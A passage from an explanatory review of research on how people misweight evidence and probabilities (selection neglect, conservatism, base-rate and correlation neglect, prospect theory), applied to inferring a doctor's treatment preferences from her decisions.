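In one task, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two more numbers stayed hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but the correct estimate, which counts each hidden number as 70, is 110. A control group saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each hidden one, so it had the same information without having to infer anything. Its mean estimate was 109.8, compared with 119.4 for the group with hidden numbers. Across all eight tasks, hiding the numbers moved estimates roughly halfway from the correct answer to the average of the visible numbers.

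That halfway figure combines two kinds of people. Across three versions of the experiment, the typical answers of 60% of participants matched either the correct method or ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Assuming that everyone neglects half of the evidence would therefore misdescribe most participants.

Participants had to pass a test on the procedure before they could start, and the control group's estimates were close to correct, so Hullman and colleagues' criticism that experiments often leave out the information needed for a right answer does not apply here. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also finds strong evidence of selection neglect, in a game where people decide on investments after seeing how other people's investments turned out. The error was worse when the other people were more sophisticated.

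Enke's further experiments suggest that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers. Neglect increased when he made the visible numbers harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. A short on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers roughly halved neglect, but feedback on six earlier tasks did not help. In the hospital, by contrast, more experienced doctors matched their tests to risk more closely, though this may reflect differences between the doctors rather than learning.

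Selection neglect does not fit Laidlaw and Russell's model neatly. The doctor who ignores ECGs gives patients with pain a 25% chance of a heart attack, which is correct for them as a group. The doctor who misreads the nurse's silence gives the same 25% to patients with pain and a normal tracing, of whom only 13% are having a heart attack, so she is not making the best use of what she knows. With c = 0.2, both doctors treat everyone with pain and nobody else. But the observer should draw different conclusions about c, because the second doctor knows about the abnormal tracings in patients without pain and still leaves those patients untreated. Her c must lie between 0.087 and 0.25, while the first doctor's could be as low as 0.016.

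### When ignoring evidence is sensible

A doctor who studied every line of every file would have time for very few patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer cite two economists who model this limit on attention. Christopher Sims, in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), assumes that people have a limited capacity to process information and use it where it improves their decisions most. Xavier Gabaix, in *A sparsity-based model of bounded rationality* (2014), assumes that people act on a simplified picture of the world that leaves out factors of little importance. In both models, an apparent error may be the best decision once the effort of deciding is included.

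Reading ECGs would reduce the loss of the doctor in the running example by 19.8 per 1,000 patients. She would need to read only those of the 360 patients with pain, since no result would lead her to treat anyone else. Each reading would therefore reduce her loss by 0.055 on average, just over a quarter of the loss from a needless treatment. Ignoring the ECGs is sensible only if the effort of reading one is a greater loss to her than that. This seems like too much effort for a glance at a sheet of paper, but it may not be for a doctor who never learned to interpret ECGs.

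Enke's results only partly support the theory. Neglect grew when the arithmetic took more effort, as expected if capacity is limited. But participants who faced hidden numbers could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 in the control group, and a simple reminder removed much of the neglect. A reminder should not have helped people who had already weighed the effort and decided against it.

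An observer who wants to infer the doctor's preferences has to decide which account applies to her. If she chose what to ignore, her choice is evidence about c. Suppose the observer believes that she had time to check only one finding, that both took equal effort, and that she picked the more useful one. She checked for pain, which is the better choice only when c is below 1/7, or 0.143. The observer would conclude that c lies between 0.016 and 0.143, which rules out the true value of 0.2. If she actually ignores ECGs because she can't read them, or because they don't come to mind, her neglect is not evidence of how she values the two mistakes, and the observer should use the wider range, up to 0.25.

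Rational inattention also means that neglect can change with the circumstances. A doctor may read the tracings on a quiet night and skip them on a busy one, or start reading them when the stakes rise. An observer who learns what she ignores in one ward therefore can't assume that she ignores the same things in another. Decision software needs her c, which may still be the same in both wards. A program that can read ECGs without any effort from her should weigh the two mistakes as she does but leave out the effort that reading takes her, since it has no reason to skip evidence that she was too busy to read.

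## Giving evidence too much or too little weight

A doctor who reads every ECG can still misjudge how much the tracing should change her mind. Most research on such misweighting uses a model from Grether (1980), who tested in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* how people combine base rates with samples. Grether starts from Bayes' rule for odds and puts an exponent on each factor:

believed odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

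The exponents a and b are the evidence weights, and both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the base rate has too little influence, an error known as base-rate neglect. If b is below 1, the person learns too little from the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism and economists call under-inference. Over-inference is the opposite error, with b above 1. An exponent of 0 means the person ignores that information altogether. For example, a = 0 for a doctor who starts from even odds whatever the base rate.

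In the running example, a doctor with a = 0.5 and b = 1 turns prior odds of 1/9 into 1/3, as if 25% of her patients were having heart attacks rather than 10%. A doctor with a = 1 and b = 0.5 knows the base rate but treats the combined likelihood ratio of 18 for pain and an abnormal ECG as if it were 4.2. She gives these patients a 32% chance of a heart attack instead of the correct 67%.

Taking logarithms turns the model into a weighted sum, so researchers can estimate a and b by regression from the probabilities people state. They need tasks in which both the base rate and the likelihood ratio vary.

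### What the observer infers

The effect of misweighting on preference inference follows from Grether's model and the threshold rule. The derivation below is original and does not come from a published source. Write logit(x) for log(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The doctor treats a patient when

a × logit(prior) + b × log(likelihood ratio) ≥ logit(c)

She therefore switches from not treating to treating when the log likelihood ratio reaches (logit(c) − a × logit(prior)) / b. An observer who assumes that she follows Bayes' rule adds logit(prior) to this number, which gives the correct log-odds for a patient at the switching point, and takes the result to be her threshold:

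logit(inferred c) = logit(c)/b + (1 − a/b) × logit(prior)

With c = 0.2, the doctor treats when her believed odds reach 1/4. If she neglects the base rate (a = 0.5, b = 1), she starts from odds of 1/3 and needs a likelihood ratio of only 3/4. The observer multiplies the correct starting odds of 1/9 by 3/4 to get 1/12, and so infers that c is 1/13. She appears to regard a missed heart attack as 12 times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually regards it as 4 times as bad.

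Conservatism (a = 1, b = 0.5) has the opposite effect here. To move from odds of 1/9 to 1/4, the doctor needs evidence that she treats as a likelihood ratio of 9/4, which requires a true ratio of 81/16. The observer computes odds of 9/16 and infers a c of 0.36, or a cost ratio of about 1.8. The doctor seems less concerned about missed heart attacks than she is, because she gives her test results too little weight.

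The size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the base rate. The table gives the inferred cost ratio for a doctor whose true ratio is 4:

| Base rate | Base-rate neglect (a = 0.5, b = 1) | Conservatism (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Both (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Over-inference (a = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 1.8 | 16 | 6 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |

A conservative doctor tends to stay with whatever the base rate recommends. When the base rate is below c, she leans towards not treating and looks tolerant of missed cases, and when it is above c, she leans towards treating and looks very afraid of them. At a base rate of exactly 20%, the error does not move her switching point. For most pairs of weights, the inferred c changes with the base rate although her preferences do not, which can help to separate error from preference.

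With only the four groups of the running example, the observer gets ranges instead of these exact figures. The doctor who neglects the base rate treats everyone with at least one finding. This includes patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain, whose probability of a heart attack she puts at 22% when it is 8.7%. Per 1,000 patients, she gives 333 needless treatments and misses 4 heart attacks, for a loss of 69.8, compared with 42.2 for the best rule. The observer infers that her cost ratio is between 10.5 and about 142. The conservative doctor correctly treats only patients with both findings. Her beliefs are badly off, but the error doesn't change her treatment decision for any patient in this ward.

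### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Laboratory research on conservatism began with bags of poker chips. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes an experiment in which one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag and draws 12 chips, replacing each before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. The surplus of four red chips gives a likelihood ratio of (7/3)^4, or about 30, so the probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. Most participants answered about 70%, which corresponds to b = 1/4 and is the answer Bayes' rule would give after a single red chip.

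Part of the gap could come from reluctance to state extreme probabilities, in which case people's decisions would be better than the probabilities they state. But the result has held up. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments in this tradition and concluded that under-inference is by far the dominant direction of bias, and that it is more severe when each piece of evidence is more informative.

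Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, proposed that people focus on how lopsided a sample is and give too little weight to its size. They told participants that a coin lands on one side three times in five, without saying which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both give three more heads than tails, so both make it 77% probable that the coin favours heads. Participants were more confident after three out of three. On this account, people should under-infer from a large sample with a modest majority, such as eight red chips out of twelve, and over-infer from a small sample with a lopsided one.

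Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments had rarely tested weak evidence. Benjamin's review covers 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, and in every treatment where participants saw a single piece of evidence, it pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. In their first experiment, Augenblick and his colleagues showed each of 500 participants one card from either a green deck with more spades than diamonds or a purple deck with more diamonds than spades, then asked for the probability of each deck. The proportions varied, so a spade was sometimes strong evidence for the green deck and sometimes almost worthless.

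Nearly everyone adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. When the card pointed to the correct deck at least two thirds of the time, participants gave the evidence too little weight, as in earlier studies. Below 60% they gave it too much, and they treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Between 60% and two thirds there was no consistent error.

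Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of evidence as the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, and estimate that

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

So b is not a constant. It falls as the evidence gets stronger, as these values calculated from the estimate show:

| True likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio as perceived | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
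| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 (chest pain) | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 6 (abnormal ECG) | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| 18 (both) | 7.2 | 0.68 |

The last row assumes that a person judges the two findings together. If she judges them separately and multiplies the two perceived ratios, she gets a combined perceived ratio of 10, so the same evidence counts for more than when she judges it together.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which conclusion a piece of news supports but not how strongly it supports it. People make a rough estimate of its strength and, knowing the estimate is unreliable, adjust it towards the strength of typical news. As a result, they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. Consistent with this explanation, the pattern was more pronounced among participants who had less experience of the task, gave more variable answers or said they were less sure. The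 theory applies only when people notice the evidence and understand its direction. When the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay close to their prior belief, as in plain conservatism.

They found the same pattern outside the card task when they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game unfolded. Early baskets are weak evidence about the result and late ones are strong evidence. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth, with the change in the third.

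Nobody knows the correct probabilities in betting and financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property that Bayesian beliefs must have whatever the evidence. On average, the sum of squared changes in belief equals the fall in uncertainty, measured as the variance of the outcome. A belief that goes from 50% to 60% and back has moved without any fall in uncertainty, and if this keeps happening, people are overreacting. In data on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, beliefs moved too much long before the outcome. Close to the outcome, they no longer moved too much and sometimes moved too little. The market evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and because Augenblick and colleagues had to use the time left before the outcome as a stand-in for the strength of the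 news.

An observer who infers the doctor's cost ratio from her decisions could be slightly or badly wrong, depending on the base rate. If she followed the estimated curve and used the base rate correctly, a true cost ratio of 4 would look like 3.7 in the ward with a 10% base rate. If she instead screened people for a disease that 1% of them have, she would need strong evidence before acting. Because she discounts strong evidence, her cost ratio would look like 0.4, as if she cared more about needless treatment than about missed disease. That exact figure is unreliable, because it extends the curve to a likelihood ratio of about 240, well beyond ordinary playing-card evidence.

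### When base rates lose their influence

The best-known evidence for base-rate neglect is Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem. A taxi has caused an accident at night. In the city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds that it was blue are 15/85 × 4 = 0.71, a probability of 41%. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy.

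People seem to trust the evidence too much here but too little with the poker chips. Grether's model can represent both errors because they concern different exponents. In Edwards's task the two bags are equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1 and stay 1 whatever the exponent. Such a task can measure conservatism but can't detect base-rate neglect. The taxi problem has an unequal base rate, but a single answer can't determine two exponents. For example, an answer of 80% fits both a = 0 with b = 1 and a = 0.5 with b = 1.63.

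The same person can make both errors at once. With a = b = 0.5, the doctor's beliefs are too close to 50% for every patient. She gives patients with both findings a 59% chance of a heart attack, when the correct figure is 67%, and patients with neither finding a 7.7% chance, when the correct figure is 0.7%. When Augenblick and colleagues repeated their card experiment with base rates of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, they found modest base-rate neglect and the same over-inference from weak evidence and under-inference from strong evidence. Allowing for the neglect did not change their conclusions about the strength of evidence.

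How people learned about the evidence also affects *a*. In *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference*, Soltani, Khorsand and colleagues (2016) had 37 people learn from experience what four shapes predicted. On each trial, participants saw four shapes, with repeats possible, and guessed whether a red or a blue target would pay out. One colour paid out three times as often as the other. Afterwards, without feedback, they estimated the chances given one, two or four shapes.

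For single shapes, all but one participant leaned too far towards the rarer colour, which is base-rate neglect. Twenty-five of them thought that one shape predicted the rarer colour when it actually predicted the common one. Yet a short survey showed that the participants knew which colour paid out more. The bias shrank with two shapes and reversed with four, where estimates leaned slightly too far towards the common colour. Soltani and colleagues argue that people never learn the base rate separately from the evidence. Instead, each shape takes on a share of the base rate, roughly a quarter when four shapes always appear together, and these shares add up as more shapes are shown. If so, a doctor trained on complete files might neglect the base rate most when she has only one finding.

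*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (Kopp, 2026) proposes that people divide limited mental capacity between the base rate and the evidence. When a task states the base rate clearly and has a simple statistical structure, as with the poker chips, the base rate gets more of that capacity and people are conservative. When the task has a story with a vivid detail, as with the witness, the evidence gets more and people neglect the base rate. Presentation also matters in other research, where people neglect base rates less when they see counts of individuals, like those in the table of 1,000 patients, or watch the experimenter pick the case at random.

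Kopp's mathematics is harder to accept. He gives the prior log-odds a weight γ between 0 and 1 and the evidence the weight 1 − γ, so in Grether's notation a and b must add up to 1, whereas under Bayes' rule they add up to 2. Even the balanced doctor, with γ = 0.5, therefore has beliefs that are always too close to 50%, like the doctor described above. The constraint also rules out the finding by Augenblick and colleagues that, for weak evidence, b is well above 1 and people neglect the base rate only modestly. Experiments could test Kopp's prediction that vivid evidence gradually loses its extra influence in settings where people can learn reliable patterns, but keeps it or gains more in noisy ones.

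Whether people overreact also depends on what they have to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they had to infer a hidden state and overreacted when they had to forecast a future outcome. Deciding whether a patient is having a heart attack is an inference, and predicting how she will be next month is a forecast. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe a similar division in the wider literature. Forecasters of economic and financial figures mostly overreact, especially for distant dates and for series in which changes soon fade. They underreact more when the horizon is short and changes persist.

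Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, explain part of this variation with a two-stage model. People first simplify the problem by attending to whatever stands out, then process the simplified version imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex settings and with noisy evidence. In several of these accounts, noise in mental processing helps cause the systematic error.

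An observer therefore can't use a value of b measured with poker chips to correct a doctor's decisions. The poker-chip task has strong evidence, an even prior and exact numbers, and the doctor may have none of these.

### Different weights for different findings

So far, one exponent has applied to all the evidence, but a doctor might give the ECG too much weight and chest pain too little. Laidlaw and Russell allow for this with a family of rules in which each finding can have any weight. The decision maker adds up the weighted findings and acts if the total reaches a cutoff. In the running example, Grether's doctor also follows a rule of this form, because each finding adds or subtracts a fixed amount on the log scale.

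The two models set the cutoff differently. Grether's doctor acts when her own mistaken probability reaches c. Laidlaw and Russell's decision maker has arbitrary weights but uses the best possible cutoff for them, as if she had learned it from long experience. A common exponent keeps the patients in the right order of risk, so a doctor with the best cutoff would make no mistakes, for any a and any positive b. In Laidlaw and Russell's model, therefore, only the weights of the findings relative to each other can cause mistakes.

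For instance, if the doctor overweights the ECG by 20% relative to chest pain, she ranks patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain above those with pain and a normal ECG. The true probabilities are 0.087 for the first group and 0.129 for the second, so this order is wrong, and no cutoff lets her treat the second group without the first. The two groups combined have a probability of 0.121, so her best rule is to treat both if c is below 0.121 and neither if it is above.

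If the observer knew her weights, this would be another restricted set of rules, and the earlier guarantee would apply. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.10 covers an observer who knows only that she uses some set of weights. The observer looks for any combination of weights, cutoff and c that fits all the decisions. The number of decisions needed now grows with 1/ε², so halving the acceptable error in c roughly quadruples that number instead of doubling it as before. The number also grows with the flexibility of the whole family of rules, which for weighted sums increases with the number of findings.

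The theorem also needs a condition called MD-smoothness. If a doctor with other weights could almost reproduce the observed decisions, she must also be able to almost reproduce the decisions the real doctor would make with a slightly different c. Laidlaw and Russell admit that this is not intuitive, but give a case where c is impossible to recover without it. Assuming that the doctor uses the best cutoff is a strong assumption too, because many of the errors in the experiments above, such as a uniformly low b, are errors in setting the cutoff.

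There is experimental evidence that people get relative weights wrong. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, showed participants two jars of red and blue balls and asked which jar a sample of 2, 5 or 10 balls had come from. Participants knew the jars were equally likely. In the hardest version, one colour made up 20% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other. Drawing a ball of this rare colour doubles the odds that the sample came from the 20% jar, while drawing one of the common colour multiplies them by 8/9. One rare ball should therefore offset almost six common ones.

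Many participants gave the rare balls too little weight. For example, a sample with one rare ball and four common ones favours the jar with more rare balls by 1.25 to 1, but someone who counts a rare ball as worth only three common ones chooses the other jar. When the two jars are mirror images, with 70% red in one and 30% in the other, a person can underweight every ball equally and still choose correctly each time, so conservatism can be visible in stated probabilities but not in choices.

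Eissa and colleagues fitted several models to each of 198 participants. In the hard version with a rare colour, a model based on Bayes' rule, often with the wrong weights or prior, best fitted 55% of them. The rest seemed to guess or follow simpler strategies, such as choosing the first jar whenever enough rare balls appeared. In the easier version, where the rare colour made up 40% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other, the share best fitted by a Bayesian model rose to 86%. Participants who used Bayes' rule with the wrong weights or prior were more biased but less erratic than those who used simple strategies.

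The researchers often could not tell which Bayesian error a participant was making. Some participants seemed to underweight rare balls, and others seemed to believe, despite the instructions, that the jar with fewer of them was more likely from the start. Both errors lead people to choose that jar too often. Of the participants assigned to either explanation, only about a third had data that strongly favoured it. Most observers of a doctor will have less evidence than these experimenters, who saw each participant make 42 choices per version in a laboratory and knew the correct answers.

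### Counting the same evidence twice

People also give evidence too much weight when they treat two reports that share a source as independent, which is called correlation neglect. Suppose the hospital installs a program that reads the same ECG tracing as the doctor and always reaches the same verdict. Its report adds no information, so the likelihood ratio of an abnormal ECG is still 6. A doctor who counts both readings multiplies the odds by 36, which is equivalent to using an exponent of 2 on the ECG and 1 on chest pain. She treats patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain because she puts their risk at 36%, when it is still 8.7%. She does not treat patients with pain and a normal ECG because she puts their risk at 6%, although their true risk is higher than that of the patients she treats. No value of c fits both decisions under Bayes' rule, so in this case an observer would at least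 notice that something was wrong.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for the error with numbers. Participants estimated an unknown quantity for which four computers had produced independent estimates. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. Participants knew how the averages were calculated and could have worked out the original four estimates. Someone who averages the four numbers shown to the second group gives the first computer's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of the correct 1/4. Many participants did something close to this, while others corrected for the overlap. As in Enke's experiments with hidden numbers, most had the arithmetic skills to find the right answer, and drawing their attention to the underlying estimates had a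 large effect.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a setting close to the running example. In its experiment, 180 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They stated how probable each disease was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The clinical history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident AI predictions improved the assessments, while uncertain ones made them worse.

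Two weighting errors explain the disappointing result. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they also treated it as independent of what they had already seen in the same image. These errors have opposite effects, and in a simple case they can cancel. If the doctor with the ECG program gave its report half the weight of her own reading, she would estimate a probability of 19% for patients with an abnormal ECG and no pain, just under her threshold, and would decide correctly for everyone in the ward. The radiologists' errors did not cancel. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless training or better design can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

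## Distorting probabilities and losses when choosing

Unlike misweighting, which gives the doctor a wrong belief, probability weighting distorts only the choice she bases on a correct belief. The best-known model of such choices is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They introduced the version in use today in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), where they also fitted formulas to people's choices.

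### The parts of prospect theory

Prospect theory assumes that people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often their present situation, and not as a final state. A value function v then turns the size of the gain or loss into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ × x^α for a loss of x

An exponent α below 1 means that each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The factor λ represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman allowed gains and losses to have different exponents, but the median estimate was 0.88 for both. Their median estimate of λ was 2.25.

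People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and at such values people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.17, and a 90% chance gets 0.77. When an option has several possible losses, the weight of each is w(probability of a loss at least that bad) minus w(probability of a worse one). The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it sometimes predicted that people would choose an option that was plainly worse than another.

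The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman used these choices to work out the sure amount that each student found as attractive as each gamble.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Median equivalent sure amount | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $50 | +$5 | +$9 | Seeks it |
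| 90% chance of winning $50 | +$45 | +$37 | Avoids it |
| 10% chance of losing $50 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $50 | −$45 | −$39 | Seeks it |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it. In separate questions about loss aversion, the typical student accepted a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the gamble also offered a 50% chance of winning about $202 or more.

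The pattern has replicated well. The research blog Data Colada counts dozens and possibly hundreds of successful replications, and even a recent critic of the usual interpretation found it in his own lottery data. The parameter values are less certain. Estimates of loss aversion in that critic's study ranged from 1.5 to almost 2, and the shape of the pattern changed when he asked for valuations differently. Individual estimates are also noisy. In the 1992 experiment, the correlation between the amounts a student gave for the same gambles in successive sessions averaged only 0.55.

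### A correct belief and a distorted choice

The following calculation is original. It applies Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to the running example, with a linear value function (α = 1) to keep the algebra simple. The reference point is the right action for each patient, so that only mistakes count as losses. Treatment brings a loss of 0.2 with probability 1 − q, and no treatment brings a loss of 0.8 with probability q. The doctor treats when

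w(q) × 0.8 ≥ w(1 − q) × 0.2

Both weights have the same denominator, which cancels. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

0.69 × logit(q) ≥ logit(0.2)

and this holds from q = 0.118 up. For a patient with pain and a normal ECG (q = 0.129), the two possible mistakes get weights of 0.198 (missing a heart attack) and 0.740 (treating needlessly). The weighted loss is 0.159 without treatment and 0.148 with it, so she treats. She therefore treats everyone with chest pain, exactly like the doctor who never opens the ECG, and her loss per 1,000 patients is the same 62 instead of 42.2.

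The inequality is also Grether's model with both evidence weights set to 0.69. A doctor who misweighted the base rate and the findings in this way would believe that the patient had a 21% chance of a heart attack, apply her threshold of 0.2 correctly, and treat. In this two-outcome problem the two errors lead to the same decision for every patient, so an observer could distinguish them only by the probabilities that the doctors state (13% and 21%). Decisions from wards with other base rates would not help, because equal weights distort a given probability by the same amount whatever the base rate. Given enough cases near the cutoff, an observer who assumed no error would infer a cost ratio of 4^(1/0.69), or about 7.5, in any ward, when the true ratio is 4. Either error exaggerates a doctor's preference between the two mistakes. A doctor who thought needless treatment four times as bad as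 a missed case would seem to think it 7.5 times as bad, while one who thought the mistakes equally bad would decide correctly.

The result is sensitive to the details of the model. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.69 together with a value exponent of 0.88, and if the doctor also has that exponent, her cutoff moves to 0.146. She then correctly leaves patients with pain and a normal ECG untreated.

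The choice of reference point matters even more. For a decision maker who minimises expected loss, the costs of the four outcomes reduce to the single number c, but the proof of this fails once she weights probabilities. The table therefore uses all four costs given earlier, which are 0 for a healthy patient left alone, 2 for a needless treatment, 10 for a treated heart attack and 18 for a missed one. It keeps α = 1 and uses the published estimates for everything else.

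| Reference point | What counts as a gain or a loss | Treats from q = | Apparent cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right action | Each mistake is a loss | 0.118 | 7.5 |
| A healthy patient left alone | Every other outcome is a loss | 0.131 | 6.6 |
| This patient, untreated | Treating a heart attack is a gain, treating needlessly a loss | 0.313 | 2.2 |

All three doctors have the same four costs and the same beliefs. In the first two rows, loss aversion multiplies every outcome by 2.25, so it cancels out. In the third row, it applies only to needless treatments, so the doctor looks less worried about missed heart attacks than she is. An observer would need to know which comparison she makes, and Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory predicts this.

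### A preference to respect or a mistake to correct

The doctor may not be making a mistake when she treats at 13%. Perhaps a small chance of disaster matters more to her than its probability suggests, and she would stand by that. If so, software meant to help her should also recommend treating the 279 patients with pain and a normal ECG. If the weighting is a mistake, the software should use c = 0.2 and recommend not treating them.

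Probability weighting is arguably a mistake in her case, because the frequencies over 1,000 patients are almost certain, which leaves little for it to distort. Treating those 279 patients means 243 needless treatments and 36 treated heart attacks. At four to one, treating the 36 heart attacks justifies only 144 needless treatments, so she would reject the policy if she saw it written down, although she carries it out patient by patient. A defender could reply that she acts for one patient at a time, and that the patient may be entitled to fear a small risk more than the averages justify.

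Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility such as probability weighting must have "normatively unacceptable consequences" (quoted in Wakker, 2025, *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*). Many economists have nonetheless read prospect theory as a description of tastes for risk, and the recent dispute began with an experiment designed to test that reading.

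Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it would open all the boxes and pay the average, in this case $22.50 for certain. The mirror is worth $22.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, so anyone who values it at less is making a mistake that costs money.

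In the main experiment, with 184 participants recruited online, the average valuations of lotteries and mirrors were nearly the same. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as a pure theory of risk attitudes would predict. Simplifying the arithmetic by using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. When students did the tasks for five times the money, the fourfold pattern in mirrors weakened to 82% of its strength in lotteries, and loss aversion to 54%. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a set of shortcuts people use because valuing a lottery properly takes effort,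 and that policy should not treat the resulting valuations as preferences.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, such as indicating that a mirror involved risk. Among the other quarter, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. A blog post on the dispute, *The emerging debate on Oprea's paper on complexity and Prospect Theory* (2025), reports from the reanalysis that 20.8% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. The average in eight earlier studies was 3.4%.

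Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Simonsohn explains on Data Colada that someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, because most of the scale lies above the correct $2.50, and will usually undervalue a 90% chance, because most of the scale lies below the correct $22.50. A direct choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 avoids this bias, because random answers split evenly between the two options. Wu, another of the critics, used direct choices like this in an experiment and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. The results did not strongly support prospect theory either, because only about half the participants took the 10% lottery.

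In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each error before continuing, and that the error rate fell sharply as they did so. He also shows that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct one in the direction of prospect theory, and about three quarters of individual departures go that way. As for the objection about careless answers, he writes in *Reply to Data Colada* that he designed the mirrors to measure exactly this behaviour.

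Both sides describe the data correctly. Among the participants who understood best, the typical person values mirrors correctly and a sizeable minority errs in a consistent direction. The objection about incoherent answers is harder to dismiss, because if participants in earlier studies were much less confused, the share of error in Oprea's sample is a poor guide to the share in those studies. The reply about training also has a weakness. *The emerging debate on Oprea's paper on complexity and Prospect Theory* points out that if the training had worked, people who made errors at the start should afterwards have behaved like those who hadn't, and they didn't.

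In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the method of comparing risky and riskless tasks on a larger scale, with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They studied two patterns related to the fourfold pattern, but not the fourfold pattern itself. One was reluctance to take small gambles. The other was the common ratio effect, in which people change their choice between two gambles when the chance of winning each falls by the same proportion. When participants understood that the riskless tasks contained no risk, both patterns shrank sharply in those tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. This is evidence against the view that the patterns are mostly errors, though Bernheim and colleagues do not claim that the risky choices were sound. Their check of whether people understood the facts failed to detect many objectively poor choices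 in the riskless tasks, so it may also miss poor risky choices.

The experiments so far show that mistakes can produce what looks like probability weighting, but not how much of it arises that way. Other explanations start from perception. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* that the weights result from sensible use of noisy internal signals about probability. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that a person who fully understood the problem and chose consistently with her aims ought to have had different aims. This suggests testing the doctor by showing her the counts for the 279 patients. If she then stops treating them, the weighting was a mistake by her own standards, and if she carries on, an observer has some reason to treat it as a preference.

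### Preference inference with risk-sensitive people

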